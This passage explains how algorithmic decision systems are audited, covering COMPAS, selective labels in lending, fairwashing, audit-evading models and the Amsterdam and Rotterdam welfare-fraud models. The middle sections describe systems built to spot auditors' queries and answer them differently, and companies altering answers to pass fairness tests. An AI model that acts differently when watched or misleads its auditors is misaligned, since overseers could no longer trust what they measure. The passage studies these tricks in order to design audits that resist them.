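They had no access to the formula, but the company's documentation describes it as a weighted sum in which only a higher current age and a higher age at first arrest lower the score. Somebody with no earlier arrests should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If so, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the effect of age alone.

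The edge was bent, with the score falling by 0.056 points per year of age up to about 33, by 0.032 until 50, and by 0.021 after that. This contradicts the documentation, which describes a linear formula. The researchers then subtracted the age effect and tried to predict what remained. Their best method had a typical error of 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

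Rudin and colleagues' objection undermines ProPublica's regression. It is weaker evidence that COMPAS doesn't depend on race, because the small improvement from 0.520 to 0.506 would also be expected if other features carried much of the same information as race. The researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use. One item is about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, and the answers could easily differ by race. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their reconstruction.

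They also criticise Tan and colleagues' mimic. They think it had the right shape but lacked the same questionnaire answers, so its curve for age may have absorbed the effect of those answers. The two analyses conflict because the mimic gave defendants aged 18 and 19 a low risk, whereas the lower edge is highest for the youngest people. An auditor can reduce such mistakes by fitting several kinds of mimic and checking whether each one's errors vary with age. But with so many answers missing, better curves may not resolve the conflict.

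### Learning only from approved borrowers

An outcome model has its own problem, which researchers call *selective labels*. A lender sees repayment only for the loans it made. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where if a judge keeps somebody in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and credit.

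Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical recorded features. Loan officers approved 400 of them after reading letters from their employers, which the lender didn't keep.

| | Applicants | Would default | Share | Does the lender find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 40 | 10% | Yes |
| Refused | 600 | 240 | 40% | No |
| All | 1,000 | 280 | 28% | No |

The supplier's system gives all of them a 25% risk, which is slightly too low. The outcome model learns from the 400 approved borrowers and predicts 10%, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the system greatly exaggerates the risk.

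Without further assumptions, the auditor can say only that between 40 and 640 of the 1,000 (4% to 64%) would have defaulted. If the officers were no worse than chance at spotting bad risks, the lower limit rises to 10%. Since 25% falls within these *bounds* either way, the auditor can't tell whether it is too high and shouldn't claim that it is.

Random approvals can narrow the range a great deal. Suppose the lender had picked 100 of the 600 refused applicants by lot and given them loans, and 38 defaulted. Each of them stands for six refused applicants, so the estimate for everybody is

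$$\frac{40 + 600 \times 0.38}{1{,}000} = 26.8\%$$

with a margin of five or six points either way. The lender pays for this with 38 bad loans, and those 38 borrowers may be worse off than if it had refused them. It also has to start before anyone asks for an audit.

A cheaper option is to give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused ones. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the data allow an exact answer only if approval depends solely on recorded information and every kind of applicant has some chance of a loan. The officers in the example broke the first condition by using the letters. A lender with a fixed threshold breaks the second because it never approves anyone above that threshold. When decision-makers knew more than the records contain, the paper offers only a range for certain measures.

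De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even if the decision-makers had no hidden information. They suggest that where experts consistently agree, their decision should replace the missing outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that this kind of combination of observed outcomes and expert decisions usually predicted best in simulations with outcomes missing in this way. However, if all the experts share a prejudice, the method can add it to the training data.

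The recorded outcomes may be biased too. Suppose 10% of borrowers in every group miss payments, but staff quietly reschedule four in ten of these loans for most customers and only one in ten for group A. The files will show defaults of 6% for most customers and 9% for group A. A system trained on those files and the auditor's outcome model will both rate group A as riskier, so comparing them won't reveal the bias. Random approvals can't fix this, so the auditor needs a second measure of the outcome, as with the hospital score that predicted costs. The dates payments reached the bank would be one such measure.

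### Explanations chosen to mislead

All these mistakes can happen when everybody is honest, but a company that wants to hide unfair treatment can also exploit the freedom to choose among explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that prefers one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant "if your income were twice as high, you would have received the loan" and not mention that belonging to the other group would have been enough.

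A company can also mislead an auditor by choosing a proxy model that looks fairer than the system it imitates. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) searched for short lists of rules that imitated an unfair system but looked fairer. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and kept the list that imitated the system most closely while at least halving that difference.

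| Data | System's gap | Mimic's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting high income; men and women | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Predicting reoffending; Black and white defendants | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

An auditor might reject the second mimic because it disagrees with the system so often. The first mimic would pass many informal standards, even though sex was its least important feature and the second most important in the system it imitated.

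A proxy model that matches a system on 90% of decisions can still hide a large gap between two groups' rates of favorable decisions. If each group has 1,000 people, changing one decision moves the gap by up to 0.1 percentage points, so the 200 mismatched decisions could hide a gap of 20 points. If one group makes up only a fifth of the 2,000 people, the same number of mismatches could hide a gap of 50 points.

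Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that proxy models built to make an unfair system look fair also work for people outside the group they were designed to persuade, and for other systems, which makes them hard to detect. They propose calculating the range of unfairness among high-fidelity proxies. If a company's proxy shows a gap of 6 points between groups and equally faithful ones show up to 15, the auditor should ask why the company chose that one. It is better still for the auditor to measure the gap in the system's own decisions and train the proxy independently.

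### Answers meant only for the auditor

A system may also mislead an auditor who can send queries, by detecting those queries and treating them differently from real cases. LIME and SHAP both query the system with altered copies of an application. LIME adds random noise to each feature, so a copy may have 2.3 late payments, which no real applicant has. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built systems that decided real cases purely by race or sex but switched to a harmless rule when the input looked artificial.

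The trick worked well on LIME, which ranked a harmless feature as the most important in every test case on two datasets and in 91% of cases on German credit data. It worked somewhat less well on SHAP. With one harmless feature as a decoy, it succeeded in 84 to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, and with two decoys, in 67 to 71%. The systems built to deceive SHAP also gave the intended discriminatory decision in only 75 to 91% of real cases, because they misclassified some real people as tests.

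Auditors can make it harder for a system to detect an audit and change its answers by using realistic queries, with whole numbers of late payments and debt ratios that match the income. They can also resubmit old applications and compare the answers with the recorded decisions. A proxy model trained on decision records has an advantage because the system made those decisions before the audit began.

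### Audits that are harder to cheat

Realistic queries don't help if the company knows it is being audited. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about scam advertisements in Japan. Meta tracked regulators' searches of its public ad library, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads that came up.

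Very few false answers can be enough. If the true gap between two groups is $d$, the auditor tolerates a gap of $\varepsilon$, and the smaller group has $n_{\min}$ people in the test, a company has to change at least

$$m = (d - \varepsilon) \times n_{\min}$$

answers to pass. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, it can hide an excess of one percentage point by changing two.

The auditor can catch false answers by including check cases whose real answers are already known, perhaps from the system's public service. If the company can't recognise these cases, the formula for Song's random samples applies to them too. With 50 check cases, the auditor would catch a company that changes 3% of its answers about 78% of the time, but one that changes 0.5% only about 22% of the time. A lender's refused applicants could supply check cases from their copies of the decision record. But the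 lender has the same records, so it could look those people up and give true answers only for them.

Godinot and colleagues add a way to hide the real test. The company first answers a much larger set of cases and commits to those answers. The auditor then retrieves a random selection, using encryption that prevents the company from seeing which ones. The researchers calculated what would happen if a company wanted to hide half of its gap and the auditor had 50 check cases:

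| Data | Answers changed, open test | Answers changed, hidden test | Caught, open | Caught, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS data, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement depends on how cautious the company is. The share of changed answers doubles in the hidden test because the company removes its entire gap to be safe whichever cases the auditor draws. If it removed only half the gap, it would change the same share of answers as in the open test and still pass about half the time. Both tests are still weak for small groups, as the hate speech figures show.

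Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, studied auditors who know the correct outcomes but not the system's real answers. Such an auditor can become suspicious if the system suddenly makes too many mistakes. The researchers proved that this check fails whenever the company knows what the auditor would find believable, because the company can then choose answers that are both believable and fair. The auditor's data therefore have to stay private, so the auditor can't rely on a public dataset.

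Even with private data, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points in experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities. Increasing the test from 100 to 5,000 cases eliminated the room for cheating in only one of the four settings shown, recognising whether somebody is smiling. Good models rarely get that wrong, so false answers stand out. Loan default is much harder to predict, so false answers would be easier to pass off as ordinary mistakes.

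Most of this research assumes the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that when several parties pool their measurements, some of them may submit false ones.

### What each level of access can establish

| The auditor has | What it can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Decision records | Gaps between groups in real decisions, if the auditor knows the groups; a mimic's estimate of what drove the scores | Which of several overlapping features the system uses |
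| Records and later outcomes | Whether the scores match the outcomes of approved applicants | The risk of refused applicants; bias in the outcomes |
| Queries the company can recognise | How the system answers the auditor when one input changes | Whether applicants get the same answers |
| Hidden queries and check cases | The same, with a known chance of catching false answers | Small gaps and small groups |
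| The model and all its software | The exact calculation, and whether a feature enters it directly | Whether this is the model that made the decisions |

Even an auditor with full access to the model therefore needs decision records. The auditor should rerun a random sample of real decisions through the model the company hands over, because the company could supply a fairer model than the one it used. If the scores match the recorded ones, the auditor no longer needs a mimic to find out how the system calculated them. An outcome model would still be useful, but its data would still have the same gaps.

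## What happened when welfare-fraud models were audited?

Amsterdam and Rotterdam each built a model to choose which welfare cases to investigate, and journalists later examined both. Amsterdam had taken many precautions, including using a readable model and testing it repeatedly for bias, while Rotterdam had taken few. Both cities gave up their models because they couldn't rule out discrimination.

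### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first review. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

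The most detailed account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology behind a journalistic investigation. The model was an explainable boosting machine, so people could read the curves showing how features affected its score. It had 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. None was sex, nationality or ethnic background, and the designers also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, describes a procedure in which one employee checked the flag, a second investigated and a third made the decision.

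Because the features were understandable, people outside the project could object to them. The city presented the model to its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council said that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and the developers removed potentially discriminatory variables, according to openresearch.amsterdam. The city went ahead even though the council wanted it to drop the whole project, which the council considered disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

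The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. One problem was the label the model was trained to predict, "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model could learn to flag foreigners more often.

The second problem was that over half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. A model trained on such data gives ordinary applicants scores that are too high. If 7% were the true share, and the cases were otherwise typical, the model would overstate everybody's log-odds by about

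$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} - \ln\frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 2.6$$

A score of 0.56 would then mean a real probability of only about 9%. Engineers who notice this can easily correct it in an additive model by lowering the intercept or raising the threshold.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Lighthouse Reports gives four measures of how the original model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

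| Measure | Share it calculates | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged, out of everybody | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged, out of everybody | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

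The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The percentages also imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled "investigation worthy", so these people can't have been typical of the city's applicants.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Its reasoning was that a needless investigation harms people, so every group should bear the same burden. This choice had a price, because

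$$\text{false positive share} = \text{share flagged} \times \text{false discovery rate}$$

If the city wrongly flagged 15% of people in each of two groups, but flagged 50% of the first group and 35% of the second overall, 30% of the flags in the first group would be wrong, compared with 43% in the second. The gap in this share, called the false discovery rate, did grow substantially when the city corrected its model.

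The city faced a hard trade-off because its model made so many mistakes. A model that made none would wrongly flag nobody in either group, and in this case it would also narrow the gap between the groups' flagging rates from 18 percentage points to 13. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed if the groups' true rates differ.

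### The first test and the correction

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

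The city tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the model, needlessly investigating women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city *reweighted* its training data, which means making some cases count more than others. Suppose the data contain 1,000 people with a Western nationality, 450 of them labelled investigation worthy, and 1,000 with a non-Western nationality, 600 of them with that label. Engineers can give each of the 450 a weight of 1.17 and each of the 600 a weight of 0.875, so that both groups count as 525. They adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction, and nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data. (These numbers are invented, but the city changed its weights in the same directions.)

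Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. In the city's tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction didn't help men, and it widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

### The live pilot

In 2023, the city piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Sources give different months for the pilot: June to August (Lighthouse Reports), April to August (openresearch.amsterdam) and April to July (the Algorithm Register).

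The bias reappeared, but in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, as one would expect from the training data. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations, but it might not have removed the bias.

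Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. That difference of 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6, could easily be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same 22% increase would be harder to attribute to chance. The project's manager said the city couldn't definitely say that the model wasn't discriminating, and the bias analysis is described as inconclusive on openresearch.amsterdam.

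That account describes the model's performance much more favorably, though, reporting that it seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports' version seems better supported, because the group has published the counts behind it. The two accounts also disagree about how the pilot was run. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process. If the model did replace it, the city could compare the pilot only with caseworkers' earlier results.

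The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

### When the city runs the auditor's tests

Lighthouse Reports had asked for the code and documents in January 2023, and the city handed them over immediately. The city later shared several versions of the model, so the journalists could invent applicants and see their scores. But European privacy law prevented the city from sharing the records of real applicants, which the journalists needed to count the model's mistakes.

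The journalists therefore wrote tests and sent them to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to its knowledge, this arrangement was the first of its kind. The totals were counts of right and wrong decisions for eight groupings by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood. They covered the training and test data, the first trial and the pilot, before and after reweighting.

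These totals revealed the problem with parents. The city had missed it because its own bias analysis didn't include whether applicants had children. But totals for one characteristic at a time can't show how the model treated people with a combination of characteristics, such as women with a migration background. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting could leave bias against such combined groups in place.

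The arrangement also relies on trust, since the officials could have changed the totals before sending them. The journalists saw no sign of this, and the figures largely matched internal reports that the city hadn't published. If the city had deposited a hash of its data before the audit began, it could at least have shown that it hadn't altered the data since.

The city also couldn't reproduce its own results. Engineers train a model on some cases and test it on others, because a model usually performs better on cases it has already learned from. Amsterdam could no longer recreate that split, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding, although the conclusions were the same. Recording which of the 3,400 cases were used for training would have taken less than half a kilobyte of storage.

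### What the precautions achieved

The trial without consequences was probably the most valuable precaution, because it exposed a serious bias before the model affected anyone. Measuring bias in the caseworkers' decisions was nearly as valuable, since the city might otherwise have assumed that the old process was fair. The readable model helped people discuss what the system should use, but its curves couldn't show how often it would wrongly flag women in 2023, which depended on who applied and what investigators found. Leaving out nationality didn't prevent an 18-point gap in flagging, and reweighting closed the gap in wrong flags only on older applications.

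None of these measures could correct the labels. City staff decided which past cases had been worth investigating and also judged whether the model's flags were right. If they shared a prejudice, it would affect both the model and the tests. A random sample of applications, judged by people who didn't know the applicants' backgrounds or the model's scores, would have been a better check.

The people involved drew different lessons. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, thought it was perhaps a mistake to start with one of the most complicated systems. When asked about using AI to evaluate applicants again, he answered "Niente, zero, nada". The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the project meant returning to caseworkers whom the city had also found biased. Amsterdam promised a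 report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

The city's public Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but does not include the pilot's results. It still describes the system as better than staff at choosing cases and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Rotterdam's 315 features

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used its model, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, on people already receiving welfare. Each year the model ranked about 30,000 recipients, and the city investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. The model consisted of 500 boosted decision trees, each with up to nine questions. Its 315 inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood, some 20 facts about language, and caseworkers' opinions. A WIRED story on the website of the Rainforest Journalism Fund illustrates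 such opinions with Sara, a hypothetical recipient whose caseworker notes that her clothing, makeup or hairstyle is unsuitable for a job application.

Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's model file after about a year of negotiation. The city refused to release the training data and instead sent charts showing how each input was distributed. The web page containing the charts also contained the underlying records, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had released them by accident. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers calls this a stroke of luck and describes American agencies that released contracts requiring tests of a fraud model but withheld the test results.

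The journalists used the model and the records to run two kinds of test. They compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. They also made two copies of the data, set everybody's sex to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. This counterfactual test covered thousands of people at once. They had to respect over 130 dependencies between inputs; for example, a person recorded as childless can't have two children. In both tests, "high risk" meant a score in the top 10%.

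| Comparison | Real groups | Same people, only this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parents in the high-risk group, relative to an even share | Almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times (one child) |
| Failing to meet the Dutch language requirement, relative to meeting it | Flagged almost twice as often | Flagged over 1.5 times as often |
| Women's average score, minus men's | 0.01 | Almost 0.02 |

Parenthood itself explained only a little of parents' higher scores, and the rest came from characteristics that tend to accompany it, such as having been in a relationship. Being female also raised the score, but women's other characteristics partly offset the effect, so an auditor who compared only the average scores of real men and women would have underestimated it.

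Effects that seem modest separately can add up. When the journalists changed all the language inputs together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as one of a single Dutch man.

The records also revealed weaknesses that nobody could have found from the model file alone. Age was by far the most important input, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, deliberately or not, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random.

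The journalists never received the investigation results for individuals. They could show that the model gave women higher scores, but not whether investigators found more violations among women or whether the model made more mistakes about them. In Amsterdam, they had counts of mistakes for each group but no individual records. An auditor needs both kinds of data to find out which inputs cause a gap between groups and whether the outcomes justify it.

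### What Rotterdam concluded

Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it never used the script. The city found bias through other internal tests, changed the selection of inputs four times, and suspended the model in 2021. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's page, outside auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them. The city accepted the journalists' general findings and concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

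*Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, says Rotterdam then tried to build a better model but gave up because it couldn't rule out discrimination. The entry also claims the old model didn't process age, but Rotterdam's own evaluations rank age as the most important input.

A committee convened by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit used the Rotterdam case to work out which models and inputs a city may use. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports its advice. The committee would allow risk profiling under strict conditions, but considered boosted trees like Rotterdam's too complex to explain. It accepted missed appointments as an input and rejected sex, postcode, literacy and professional appearance. It also accepted age, although Amsterdam's Participation Council had called the use of age discriminatory.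 The committee recommended selecting some people at random as well, so that a model's past selections would not keep reinforcing its later ones.

### Rules and audits since then

In October 2024, the Dutch data-protection authority set five conditions for public bodies that use risk profiling without a specific law. They include checking for discrimination before use, repeating the check periodically, involving humans meaningfully, and making the profiling sufficiently known to the people affected. The government adopted this advice, but Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, doubts that the advice fully meets European privacy and human-rights law. Amsterdam's experience supports at least the periodic checks, since its corrected model passed the main test and then failed within months.

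IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* reports that a separate discrimination test for auditing public bodies remains voluntary. Amnesty International wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms altogether (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026).

Banning the models would leave the decisions to people, who need auditing too. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis by the Dutch national benefits agency, UWV, that Dutch media revealed in October 2026. The analysis found that the agency's fraud unit had fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly than others. UWV's board had known of the analysis since December 2025.
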